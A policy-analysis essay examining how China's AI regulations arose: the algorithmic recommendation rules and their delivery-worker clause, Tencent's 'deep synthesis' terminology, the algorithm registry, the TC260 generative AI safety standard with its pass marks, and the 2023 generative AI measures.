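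It is less certain that the CAC put the two items on the list. Sheehan cites no document in which the agency asked for this, and other agencies were active too. The office against pornography had fined Toutiao months before the CAC's Beijing branch acted, and the ministries that raised face swapping with the legislature remain unnamed. Sheehan credits the CAC with the three-week download ban of 2018, but Caixin Global attributed it only to "regulators" and said it was meant to "regulate the broadcasting market", which sounds more like the work of the broadcasting authority. The CAC clearly benefited from the outline and may well have lobbied for it, but the lobbying is inferred from the benefit.

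### What the two cases have in common

In both cases, an event drew wide attention in China, it touched on a concern the Party already had, and an agency was ready to act. The history gives some idea of how much each of these factors matters, though Sheehan does not present them as formal conditions.

The deepfake case is good evidence that domestic events matter. Chinese state media knew about the technology by August 2018, but the known official responses came only after the Yang Mi clips and then after Zao. Toutiao is a less clear example because no single scandal set off the campaign. The app had grown for years, and Zhang's interview made an existing conflict hard to ignore. The companion chatbot rules show that the event can also happen abroad, since the best-known incident in that case was a death in Florida.

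An event may not make a technology a target for regulation if the Party sees it as a different kind of problem. In 2016 a college student died after undergoing a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's main search engine. A public uproar and a government crackdown followed, and Liu Deliang proposed his algorithm registry at that time. China did not create one until the recommendation rules of 2021. One possible reason is that Baidu's advertisements harmed customers but did not threaten the Party's control of the news. The CAC was also only two years old in 2016, so this case alone cannot show that the Party's view of the problem caused the delay.

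An agency's readiness to act probably explains the least about why a technology becomes a target. At least three agencies punished Toutiao or its sister apps in less than a year, so China had plenty of regulators willing to act against a company in political trouble. Which agency wins the competition to regulate matters more. The CAC won in this case, and both regulations ended up centred on content control.

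### How far the rules came from the top

Sheehan says that party-state concern about online content first prompted both regulations. This is consistent with his claim that the leaders did not dictate the rules, because the party-state also includes people below them, such as newspaper commentators and CAC bureau chiefs. But it means that companies and internet users only caused the events, while people inside the party-state decided that these were problems for the government to solve.

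There is also evidence that Xi himself took part in the case of algorithms. On January 25, 2019, all seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, went to *People's Daily* for a study session on digital media. In his speech, reprinted in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's bulletin for student Party secretaries, *支书参阅* (2019), Xi called for using a "mainstream value orientation" to steer algorithms. He also said that no form of media was beyond the law, and told regulators to carry out their duty to supervise new media. Sheehan's 2024 paper does not discuss this speech.

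The CAC's rules use much the same language. The draft content ecosystem regulation of September 2019 told companies to build recommendation systems that "promote mainstream values", according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’*. The 2021 recommendation rules refer to "mainstream value orientations", which is almost exactly Xi's phrase. In *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, Wan, a scholar of Marxism, bases a theory of how to govern algorithms on Xi's phrase.

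*People's Daily* had been attacking algorithms for two years by then, so Xi did not start the campaign. A 2018 commentary in the paper said that technology should spread "mainstream values", according to the South China Morning Post. Xi seems to have taken up an argument that was already circulating and given it his authority. But the newspaper had itself been applying his February 2016 demand that the media serve the Party. It is hard to say where the sequence begins, and the process looks much more top-down if the story starts with Xi's 2016 visit than if it starts with Zhang's interview.

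Xi spoke only briefly about algorithms, but he named the technology, said which values should govern it and told regulators to do their job, more than two and a half years before the CAC published its draft. Sheehan's phrase "direction of travel" slightly understates this. He is right, though, that Xi left a lot for others to decide, including the registry, the off switch for users and the rules on delivery workers' pay, none of which Xi mentioned.

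Face swapping fits Sheehan's claim better. He cites no speech by Xi on the subject, and in the known steps, ministries, a legislative committee and the CAC were all reacting to things that had become popular online. The Central Committee listed deepfakes only after the legislature had drafted a ban and the CAC had issued its first rules.

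## How journalists, scholars and companies change a rule

Article 20 of the recommendation rules protects workers scheduled by algorithm, an issue unrelated to the Party's quarrel with Toutiao. Sheehan calls the article's arrival "mysterious" and uses it to show that people outside the party-state can add to a rule. His other main example is the term "deep synthesis", which Tencent, the company behind WeChat, promoted as a replacement for "deepfake".

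### Delivery riders and *Renwu* magazine

By 2020 about six million people in China delivered restaurant meals on electric bikes and scooters. Two apps, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market. Their software assigned orders to riders and set each trip's route, delivery time and pay. The companies competed fiercely and often tuned the software to minimize both delivery times and pay. Many riders were migrants from the countryside without a proper contract or social insurance.

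Chinese labour sociologists, including Sun Ping, had spent years surveying riders before the subject became a public issue. They developed concepts for how algorithms, platforms, workers and customers affect one another, often drawing on the work of American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who studies algorithms as a form of culture.

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* ("People") turned this research into a long investigation called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publishing house but sometimes takes risks, and censors had removed its interview with an early coronavirus whistleblower. The article explained how impossible deadlines made riders run red lights and ride against traffic. One rider, Wei Lai, described seeing a bus kill another rider who had set off a few seconds before the light changed. Wei did not stop, because his own order was late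 and the app was already offering him the next one.

The article went viral. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible delivery time". Many commentators said these changes just moved the burden onto customers. State media then joined in. A leading television anchor demanded that the platforms treat riders as "people, not machines" and called for more government oversight. Newspapers tied to different parts of the party-state proposed different remedies, from changing the algorithms to changing riders' contracts.

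The government's main response came ten months later. On July 7, 2021, the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month, eight bodies led by the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security issued guidance for platform workers in general, and seven agencies issued guidance for food delivery. The seven agencies told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times and to adopt a "moderate" one. On August 27, the CAC published its draft of the recommendation rules.

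### When the clause entered the rules

Sheehan's 2024 paper is inconsistent about whether the August draft already contained the worker clause. DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2021), shows that it did, as Article 17.

The clause on delivery workers changed little between the draft and the final version. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), a translation of the final version, lists five main changes from the draft, none of which concerns delivery workers. The agencies moved the clause to Article 20 and named pay and rest, where the draft had mentioned only workers' "rights and interests".

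The labour ministry's July guidance makes a more revealing comparison. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, prints the guidance in Chinese and English in its issue *(New) labor rules for gig workers & Big Tech in China*.

| | Labour guidance, July 2021 | CAC draft, August 2021 | Final rules, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the algorithms decide | Joining and leaving the platform, allocation of orders, pay per order, the platform's commission, make-up and payment of wages, working hours, rewards and penalties | Allocation of orders, make-up and payment of wages, working hours, rewards and penalties | The same four matters |
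| Workers' say in the algorithms | Platforms must hear trade unions or workers' representatives and publish the result | None | None |

The four matters in the CAC's draft appear in the labour guidance in the same order and the same Chinese characters, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The CAC's drafters probably shortened the labour ministry's list, unless both bodies took it from a third document. They had the opportunity, because the two bodies worked together on the food delivery guidance. Sheehan names the CAC as one of the two lead agencies on that guidance, and Cheng (2021), in *Guideline offers relief for nation's 7m harried food delivery workers*, lists the labour ministry among the seven agencies involved.

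The July documents help explain Article 20, which Sheehan does not see as clearly connected to the concerns of the CAC or its fellow regulators. SAMR, the market regulator, signed both documents as well as the final recommendation rules. *Renwu* may have put the riders on the agenda, but labour officials had already turned the riders' complaint into regulatory language by the time the CAC published its draft.

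The August draft also weakens Sheehan's inference that the ban on unfair competition came from SAMR. The draft already prohibited platforms from manipulating rankings and search results for "improper competition". The final rules gave competition its own article and also banned monopolistic conduct. SAMR may well have asked for these changes, but they expanded an existing prohibition.

### The magazine article and Xi's campaign

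Advisers told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article prompted the worker clause. They are good witnesses to what people discussed while drafting the CAC's rules. But if the wording came from the labour ministry, that ministry's reasons for acting matter just as much, and the CAC's advisers may not have known them.

Xi's "common prosperity" campaign could explain the clause without the magazine's influence, because agencies were already punishing platform companies for many kinds of conduct. Reuters' *China issues draft guidelines for internet recommendation algorithms* (2021) described the CAC's draft as part of a crackdown covering issues from monopolistic behaviour to consumer privacy. Officials who wanted platforms to treat ordinary people better would probably have noticed the millions of badly paid riders eventually.

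The breadth of the labour guidance supports this explanation. It also covers ride-hailing drivers, truck drivers and online sellers, and it deals with minimum pay, accident insurance, schooling for workers' children and places to rest and use a toilet. An article about food delivery can hardly account for all that. In the CAC's draft, the clause after the one on workers bans unreasonable price discrimination against consumers. Sheehan does not trace that clause to any magazine exposé, so the CAC was evidently willing to add economic protections without one.

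The common prosperity campaign does less to explain why the authorities chose to regulate algorithms. If the government had only wanted riders to earn more, it could have set a minimum rate per delivery and left the software alone. The order to stop using "the strictest algorithm" addresses *Renwu*'s specific charge that software was setting deadlines riders could not meet safely. That diagnosis came from the sociologists, who had spent years developing it, rather than from the campaign.

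The campaign would probably have produced some protection for platform workers in 2021 anyway, but the sociologists and the magazine were probably the reason so much of it concerned algorithms. If so, the CAC's clause depended on both the campaign and their work, because without the attention to algorithms, the labour guidance would have given an internet regulator little to copy. This reading gives the journalists a smaller role than the advisers gave them.

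Sheehan gives another reason to think public anger mattered to the CAC in particular. The agency monitors and censors online discussion, which makes it more aware of an outcry than other regulators and quicker to respond.

### What the clause did for riders

An engineering manager at one of the two platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority for its engineers. Both companies emphasized in their public filings in the algorithm registry that they had relaxed their deadlines, and Meituan wrote that its software makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a longer estimate helps riders only if the platform does not fill the extra time with more orders. Sheehan did not try to measure the effect on riders, but the anecdotes he had heard suggested that the work was still gruelling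 and insecure.

The clause is also hard to enforce. The final rules set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches of some other articles, but for breaches of Article 20 they leave officials to apply whatever other laws and regulations provide. The article on "mainstream value orientations" has no fine of its own either, so the omission does not show that the CAC cared less about riders than about content. But it matters more to riders, because labour law is of limited use to people who are not formally employees. China Labour Bulletin's *High-level guidance on platform employment lacks teeth* (2021) traces many of their grievances to the lack of a formal employment relationship. It also points out that the labour ministry's July guidance left local governments to decide how to implement it.

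The labour authorities have since renewed the demand, which the CAC left out of its version, that workers have a say in the algorithms. In February 2024 the labour ministry told platforms to ask for opinions before changing algorithms that affect workers, according to Xinhua's *China publishes guidelines to better protect rights of workers in platform economy* (2024). In April 2026 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council went further, requiring that workers have the right to be informed about algorithm rules, take part in making them and choose among them, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens protection of rights in new occupations* (2026). The 2021 guidance had already required consultation, so the repetition suggests that many platforms had done little of it.

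### Tencent and the word "deepfake"

In early 2020, Tencent owned streaming services, a film studio and some of the world's most successful online games, so it had a lot to gain from software that generates faces, voices and scenes. But the CAC had just restricted deepfakes in its rules on online audio and video, and more regulation was clearly coming. The usual Chinese term for a deepfake, *shendu weizao*, literally means "deep forgery", which made it difficult to ask the government for leniency.

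In May 2020 Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house think tank, published a report proposing *shendu hecheng*, "deep synthesis", as the general term for AI-generated content. The institute called it "amateur and unscientific" to describe all such content as deepfakes, and argued that the label stigmatized a technology with uses in entertainment, education and health care. It predicted that commercial uses could take off in 2020.

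The report described how the word "deepfake" originated in pornography, discussed fraud, misinformation and election interference, and reviewed proposed American and European laws. It accepted that some regulation might be necessary, but concluded that deep synthesis would not erode truth in society and that governments should take a tolerant and prudent approach without rushing. Sheehan notes that these conclusions suited Tencent, but he considers the report well researched and thinks it was right about the word "deepfake", which Chinese policy writers were using for many things that were not attempts to deceive anyone.

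Tencent continued to promote "deep synthesis" that summer. The title of Tencent Research Institute's *“AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典,一文解读趋势、前景与治理* (2020) states that "AI deep synthesis" had entered the Civil Code for the first time. The legislators had written about "fabrication" using information technology, so the institute was applying its own neutral term to a ban on forgery. In its artificial intelligence white paper (2020), Tencent presented deep synthesis as a source of growth for digital content and asked lawmakers to consider international competition and the technology's economic value. Hao (2020) kept the word "deepfakes" in the headline *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*, but quoted the white paper's description of the technology as "highly creative and groundbreaking" and its advice that regulators "be prudent".

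The term "deep synthesis" was new to Chinese state media. It became somewhat more common in policy discussions over the next eighteen months, and in January 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) put it in the title of a draft regulation.

Nobody has shown how the term got into the draft. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's government relations staff may have lobbied for it, or that regulators picked it up after it had become common among specialists. Companies had at least one official channel in January 2020, when the industry committee studying deepfakes for the CAC asked them to submit descriptions of their software and any recommendations. Tencent could have argued for the term there, but Sheehan does not report that it did.

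Two official documents help date the change. In December 2020, seven months after Tencent's report, the Party's Central Committee still used the word "deepfakes" when listing problems that needed rules. By August 2021, the CAC's draft on recommendation algorithms referred to "generative or synthetic" algorithms, using the same Chinese word for synthesis as Tencent. According to DigiChina's translation, the draft also required platforms to label any unlabelled content from such algorithms before it could spread further. So the CAC was using more neutral language, and had a broad idea of what needed labels, five months before it published the deep synthesis draft.

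Sheehan suggests that Tencent's report partly backfired. Regulators had been worried mainly about face swapping. To show how useful the technology was, Tencent described many other kinds of AI-generated media, and the CAC's definition then covered them too, including generated text and image enhancement. The University of Hong Kong's glossary entry *deepfake 深度偽造* quotes a television report from December 2022 which observed that "deep synthesis" covered more than the Central Committee's "deepfakes".

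Tencent may therefore have helped bring more of its own products under regulation. Sheehan acknowledges that the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway, and the August 2021 draft makes this somewhat more likely, at least for labelling. But Tencent's report had been out for fifteen months by then, so it could still have influenced the drafters.

The CAC adopted Tencent's term but not its advice to wait, and published a draft twenty months after Tencent's report. Sheehan thinks the result may have been a more far-reaching but somewhat less severe regulation. It is plausible that the regulation covers more, but it is impossible to check whether it is less severe without knowing what a regulation on "deepfakes" would have contained. The final rules still ban fake news and require digital watermarks on everything. The evidence that Tencent changed the rule's name is much stronger than the evidence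 that it softened any requirement.

Companies can also influence a rule by getting provisions removed, which Sheehan hardly examines in his 2024 paper because he concentrates on additions. The August 2021 draft of the recommendation rules prohibited "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels that platforms attach to people in order to choose content for them. Toner and colleagues point out that the final version dropped this prohibition. The draft also required platforms to make their ranking and search rules more transparent, which the final version only encourages. Both changes suited the platforms, but there is no public evidence that the platforms asked for them. The agencies also tightened the rules by raising the maximum fine from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan. Two years later, the generative AI measures softened much more between draft and final version.

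### Limits on outside influence

Officials adopted the riders' complaint while police were detaining riders who made it. Delivery workers had been striking more often in the years before the *Renwu* article, and police often detained the strike leaders. China Labour Bulletin recorded 34 protests by delivery workers in 2020. In January 2021 an Ele.me driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organizer. About six months later the government told platforms to pay riders fairly and on time. Sheehan describes this combination as part of the party-state's "playbook", in which it arrests people who organize collective action without permission and passes measures against whatever angered the public.

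The labour guidance of July 2021 shows that the government preferred workers to participate through official unions that would guide them. The official trade union federation co-signed the guidance, which, in Pekingnology's translation, tells unions to recruit platform workers, give them "ideological and political guidance" and teach them to defend their rights in a "rational and lawful manner". The April 2026 guidelines promise workers a part in making algorithm rules, but also call for guiding them towards "reasonable expectations" about income.

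Carnegie's "world of ideas" is open to arguments but not to independent organizations. The riders' complaint reached policymakers after academics had studied it and the state-owned magazine *Renwu* had published it. Reverse engineering a regulation can therefore give too much credit to people who write, because a strike seldom leaves behind a phrase that a researcher can later find in the text. The riders' 34 protests in a year may have worried officials as much as *Renwu*'s article did. Without the protests, the article might have caused only a week of anger online.

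The magazine *Renwu* criticized two companies, and Tencent wanted lighter regulation for its industry. Neither asked the state to limit its own use of algorithms. Sheehan concludes that the rules give Chinese citizens "meaningful protection" from companies but not from the party-state. China's registry covers private companies' algorithms, whereas New York City's directory covers those of public agencies. A rider can cite Article 20 of the recommendation rules when Meituan's software sets an impossible deadline, but the rules don't help someone the police have singled out with an algorithm.

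The deep synthesis rules have a similar gap. Jamestown Foundation's *Deepfakes with Chinese Characteristics* argues that the rules do not appear to apply to operations by bodies affiliated with the Chinese state. The foundation links the Ministry of Public Security to Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that spreads propaganda, including deepfakes. The ministry co-signed the deep synthesis rules and helps enforce them.

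## How agencies draft, negotiate and enforce a rule

The riders' complaint and Tencent's preferred term became law only after CAC officials wrote them into a draft and other agencies agreed to sign it. Outsiders see little of this stage. Sheehan pieced together the steps that he says appear to have produced the recommendation and deep synthesis rules, but he does not present them as a fixed procedure.

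### A committee studies the problem

When the CAC took up AI, it had plenty of experience controlling online content but limited in-house knowledge of the technical and legal details. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) for help. Several ministries had prompted the alliance's creation two years earlier, and its members include companies, universities and state bodies. CAICT, Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the alliance's new Cyberspace Technical Committee. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, MIIT, so the CAC was relying on another ministry's experts more than two years before that ministry co-signed the recommendation rules.

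In its first year the committee worked on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the use of AI to detect illegal content. It drafted a pledge in which companies that use recommendation algorithms promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020 the AIIA had turned these requirements into a test and was offering a certificate for "trustworthy" news recommendation systems. The committee mostly gathered information on deepfakes, but it also began writing a method for testing detection software and built a prototype system for managing fabricated videos.

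The AIIA's certificates do not give companies full legal protection, but companies want them because they give clues about where regulation is heading and help sell products to government buyers.

The pledge looks like an early version of the 2021 rules, which also gave users more choice and required platforms to spread "positive energy". Both ideas were already in the CAC's own content regulation of December 2019, so the committee may have been passing the agency's wishes on to companies as much as giving the agency new ideas.

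Chinese officials call this approach "collaborative governance", and they used it for the sharing economy before AI. How much say companies get varies over time. Sheehan says the CAC left much to self-regulation from 2015 to 2019 and was far more hands-on from 2020 to 2022. In September 2023 the AIIA set up a similar committee for AI safety and security, headed by Shi Lin, the CAICT director who had led the 2019 committee. Sheehan recommends following such groups to anticipate what Chinese regulators will do next.

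### Who writes the draft

The CAC has more than a dozen bureaus, and one of them takes the lead on each regulation. Its Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law seems to have drafted the recommendation and deep synthesis rules, and its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau seems to have drafted the generative AI measures. The choice of bureau affects which outside experts the CAC consults, because each bureau chief has a personal network and may prefer lawyers to engineers or the reverse.

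A hundred or more experts may advise on a regulation. Some only give general comments, while others write parts of the text, sometimes as members of a formal "expert drafting small group". The CAC does not always publish the names of its advisers, although some scholars advertise the role themselves.

This supports Carnegie's claim that experts supply much of the content, but they do so largely by invitation. Officials decide whom to ask and which suggestions to keep. A scholar with no contacts in the lead bureau may have to wait for the public comment period, when the rule has already been drafted.

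The draft then goes through several rounds:

1. The lead bureau sends it to the other bureaus of the CAC.
2. The CAC sends it to other ministries and agencies.
3. The CAC publishes it, usually under its own name, and invites comments from companies, experts and ordinary citizens.
4. The CAC revises the text and consults the ministries again.
5. The CAC publishes the final version, often with other agencies as co-signatories.

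For the recommendation rules, the last three steps took about four months. Comments on the August draft were due by September 26, 2021, according to DigiChina. The CAC adopted the revised text at an office meeting on November 16, according to a translation of the official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022). The four agencies signed the rules on December 31.

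The ministries see the text before the public does, so a draft that carries only the CAC's name may already include other agencies' demands. A likely example is the clause on delivery workers, which the CAC probably adapted from the labour ministry's guidance.

### What the CAC gets from a co-signatory

In Sheehan's view, the CAC brings in other agencies at the end to win their support and add to its enforcement powers. SAMR was a valuable partner in 2021, when it was campaigning against monopolies and Alibaba was fined $2.8 billion, as Singer and Sheehan recount.

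In return, Sheehan infers, SAMR seems to have got a separate article on competition in the final rules. Among other things, the article bars platforms from using algorithms to restrict other providers unreasonably. DigiChina's translators also thought the article probably reflected SAMR's role, but they relied on the same change in the text and the same new signature, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

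The August draft already had a narrower ban, so any bargain that autumn was over making it broader and more prominent. SAMR could also have asked for the narrower ban during the first ministerial round, when it was in close contact with the CAC because the two agencies jointly led the July guidance on food delivery. SAMR quite likely influenced the rules, but nobody outside the agencies can say exactly when it did so or what the CAC conceded.

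Agencies seem more willing to sign principles than binding rules. On September 17, 2021, three weeks after publishing its draft, the CAC issued general guidance on governing algorithms with eight other bodies. Only three of the eight (MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and SAMR) later signed the recommendation rules. The five that did not included the science ministry and the broadcasting regulator. They may have had no interest in enforcing the rules, or the CAC may have preferred to keep out a rival such as the broadcasting regulator.

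The CAC still works this way. According to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), it alone published the draft rules on companion chatbots, and four other departments joined it in April 2026 to issue the final version, which also bars companies from giving users' conversations to third parties. The most consequential co-signatory so far has been the economic planning commission, the NDRC, which co-signed the generative AI measures.

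### Where the algorithm registry came from

Sheehan considers the algorithm registry the most consequential feature of the first two regulations, although few people remarked on it at the time. Its Chinese name uses the word *bei'an*, which means filing something for the record. A *bei'an* is explicitly not a licence. Chinese authorities keep many such records, including the colour of each car. The bureau that later became MIIT started the first online registers, which covered non-commercial websites.

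At a 2016 forum on the Baidu advertising scandal, the legal academic Liu Deliang proposed a registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm. Otherwise, he argued, neither the public nor regulators could tell whether Baidu had altered its results for money. In 2019 he told the newspaper *Legal Daily* that companies should have to disclose their algorithms publicly so that society could oversee them.

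The New York example came up later, when the CAC was consulting experts on the recommendation rules. New York's mayor had ordered city agencies to disclose the algorithms they use to make decisions. One entry in the resulting directory describes a "growth model" for assessing teachers, which compares their students' results with projections based on earlier achievement, disability and economic disadvantage. The public entries in China's registry similarly describe what an algorithm is for, roughly how it works and sometimes what data its developers trained it on.

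Sheehan notes that publishing a description of each entry was new for a Chinese registry. Liu's proposal and New York's directory both involved public disclosure, so outsiders most plausibly influenced that feature. If so, they influenced the less important part of the registry, because the CAC keeps most company filings private to protect trade secrets.

### What companies file

The recommendation rules require companies to file within ten working days of launching a service if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilize people. This category is broad enough that the first batch of filings the CAC published, in August 2022, included search filters and an app with tips for parents. Many companies were unsure whether they had to file.

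The regulation requires only basic facts, such as the algorithm's name, its type and where the company uses it, along with a security self-assessment. The registry's user manual, the subject of Sheehan and Du's *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), requires more information but does not explain what the self-assessment should contain. Sheehan thinks companies probably follow a 2018 CAC document on assessing internet services that can influence public opinion.

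Companies file separately for each algorithm, and some have had to make more than five filings for one app. According to a 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun, the rules cover algorithms that generate, personalize or rank content, filter searches, or schedule work. A large delivery or shopping app could easily use most of these.

At first, officials could do little with the information. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that CAC officials at one meeting "displayed little understanding of the technical details", so ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms with metaphors. The registry was hardly a serious technical check at that point, but it brought officials into regular contact with the companies, and later regulations could use it without requiring a new system.

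### How filing became approval

The deep synthesis rules extended the registry to companies that supply the technology to other providers. The generative AI measures of July 2023 did not explicitly change the procedure and only referred developers to their existing duties. In practice, though, regulators began to accept a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe enough. Companies and officials settled what counted as safe enough case by case.

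Under the recommendation rules, a company launches its service and then files. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), a technical standard for the generative AI measures, reversed this order. A developer had to test its model against every requirement and submit the results before the service went online.

Researchers disagree about whether China now has a licensing system. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts Sheehan's view with that of the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang. Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launching. Sheehan thinks regulators treat the process "more like a licensing regime".

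Both descriptions could be accurate, but for different products. The latest announcement from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), distinguishes two procedures. Generative AI services complete a filing with the national CAC. An application that merely calls an already filed model only has to register with a local office, and must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number. So a start-up that builds on DeepSeek's model faces a much easier process than DeepSeek itself.

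Sheehan's description fits model developers better. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that they had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Filing still takes that long even with official help, so it involves more than submitting a record.

### The test a model has to pass

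TC260's draft standard of October 2023 replaced some of the case-by-case bargaining with numbers. The committee finalized it as a technical document in February 2024. A national version was open for consultation from May to July that year, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the resulting standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, on April 25, 2025, and it has been in force since November 1.

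The pass marks are the same in the 2023 draft and the national standard:

| What the developer tests | Pass mark | Place in the national standard |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or "unhealthy" content in any one source of training data | At most 5% | Main text |
| Acceptable items in a manual sample of at least 4,000 pieces of training data | At least 96% | Reference appendix |
| Acceptable items in an automated check of at least 10% of the training data | At least 98% | Reference appendix |
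| Acceptable answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% | Main text |
| Refusals on at least 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | Reference appendix |
| Refusals on at least 300 questions the model should answer | At most 5% | Reference appendix |

Sheehan's 2024 paper gives the limit for each training dataset as 4 percent. This figure seems to come from confusing the 5 percent limit for a single source with the 96 percent pass mark for a sample of the whole collection.

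An answer fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, which do not include loss of human control over AI. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", a heading that covers inciting subversion and harming the national image but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial offences such as infringing copyright, and seven are harms to individuals, such as invading their privacy. The remaining two, grossly inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones, matter mainly in sensitive uses such as medicine.

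The limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing by making the model decline every political question. The questions a general-purpose model should answer must include at least 20 each on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The other tests penalize the model for unacceptable answers.

*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The Chinese drafters used "security" in their English title for the standard, but translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" because they thought the text was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. That is a fair description of some of the standard, but much of the testing it requires of developers covers what the model says about politics.

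### What changed in the standard and who wrote it

The requirements that accompany the numbers did change. In the 2023 draft, a model's output "shall not contain erroneous content", whereas the national standard asks for technical measures to reduce errors. The draft also prohibited developers from building on a foundation model that had not been through filing, and from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. Neither prohibition is in the main text of the national standard. But the standard now requires developers to check each data source before and after collecting from it, look for hidden backdoors in their models and follow new rules for models that run on phones.

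The February 2024 version, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, included an instruction for companies to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of the technology. The main text of the later national standard has nothing similar.

Most of the pass marks are now in an appendix marked "for reference", and the whole standard is formally voluntary. But its stated purposes include supporting the filing process, so a developer that wants approval has good reason to follow it. CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing new models so quickly.

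Unlike the regulations, the standard lists its authors. It names about forty organizations, more than half of them companies, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. The list also includes a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and Zhang Linghan, one of the legal scholars whom Sheehan considers influential. The list is some of the best documentary evidence for Carnegie's view that people outside government help write Chinese AI rules, because it does not depend on anonymous advisers.

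Still, the list does not show who proposed what. The companies helped write the test for their own models, yet none of the pass marks fell between the October 2023 draft and the final version. The companies may have influenced the pass marks before that draft, or may have cared more about the requirements that TC260 dropped.

Companies also do much of the testing. Each developer builds its own bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it could make easy. The 2023 draft let developers test their models themselves or hire someone else to do it. But Singer and Sheehan report that specialized CAC teams have also audited models directly, with a strong focus on how they respond to politically sensitive questions.

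### How many services get through

Singer and Sheehan count 64 generative AI services that completed the filing in 2023 and 238 in 2024. They describe these as approvals for the algorithm registry, although the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announces them separately, as filings under the generative AI measures. For 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reports 446 in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). According to the CAC, the total had reached 1,245 by October 31, 2026, which implies 497 in the first ten months of that year.

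| Period | Services filed | Average per month | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from July) | 64 | At least 11 | None reported |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 520 |
| Total | 1,245 | | 955 |

The 133 services that completed the filing in September and October 2026 included three that run on phones and one chatbot designed for human-like interaction.

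Singer and Sheehan treat the jump from 64 to 238 as a sign that the authorities had become more confident in their ability to control what chatbots say. The jump is smaller in monthly averages, because the measures came out only in July 2023. The faster growth since then fits their interpretation better, but it also fits the simpler explanation that many more companies now have something to file. The CAC's announcement omits the number of applications rejected or withdrawn, so the share approved is unknown.

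The figures also leave out everything that reaches the public without approval. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the July newsletter of the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the CAC's two lists at the end of October. Some of the 14,000 may have been on the lists and broken other rules, but the CAC probably still controls the few hundred companies that develop models much more tightly than the many small products built with them.

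## Generative AI, the delayed AI law and Carnegie's forecasts

Few people expected the CAC to soften the strict draft on generative AI that it published in April 2023. Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, notes that DigiChina asked ten specialists about the draft that month and none explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul. Brussee also compared the drafts and final versions of 25 CAC documents and found that the agency had rewritten only one more heavily than the generative AI draft.

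### What changed between April and July

The April column of the table comes from DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The July column relies mostly on Sun and Zeng's comparison of the two versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
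|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must "take effective measures to improve" its quality |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not produce the content again | Stop and remove the content at once and report it; no three-month deadline |
| Uses that do not serve the public | No exemption | Exempt |
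| What users type in | Providers may not use it to profile them | No such ban |
| Fines set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The July wording on training data requires companies to take steps to improve their data, but not to achieve a particular result. The three-month clause would have been expensive because a company might have had to retrain its model whenever users reported a forbidden answer.

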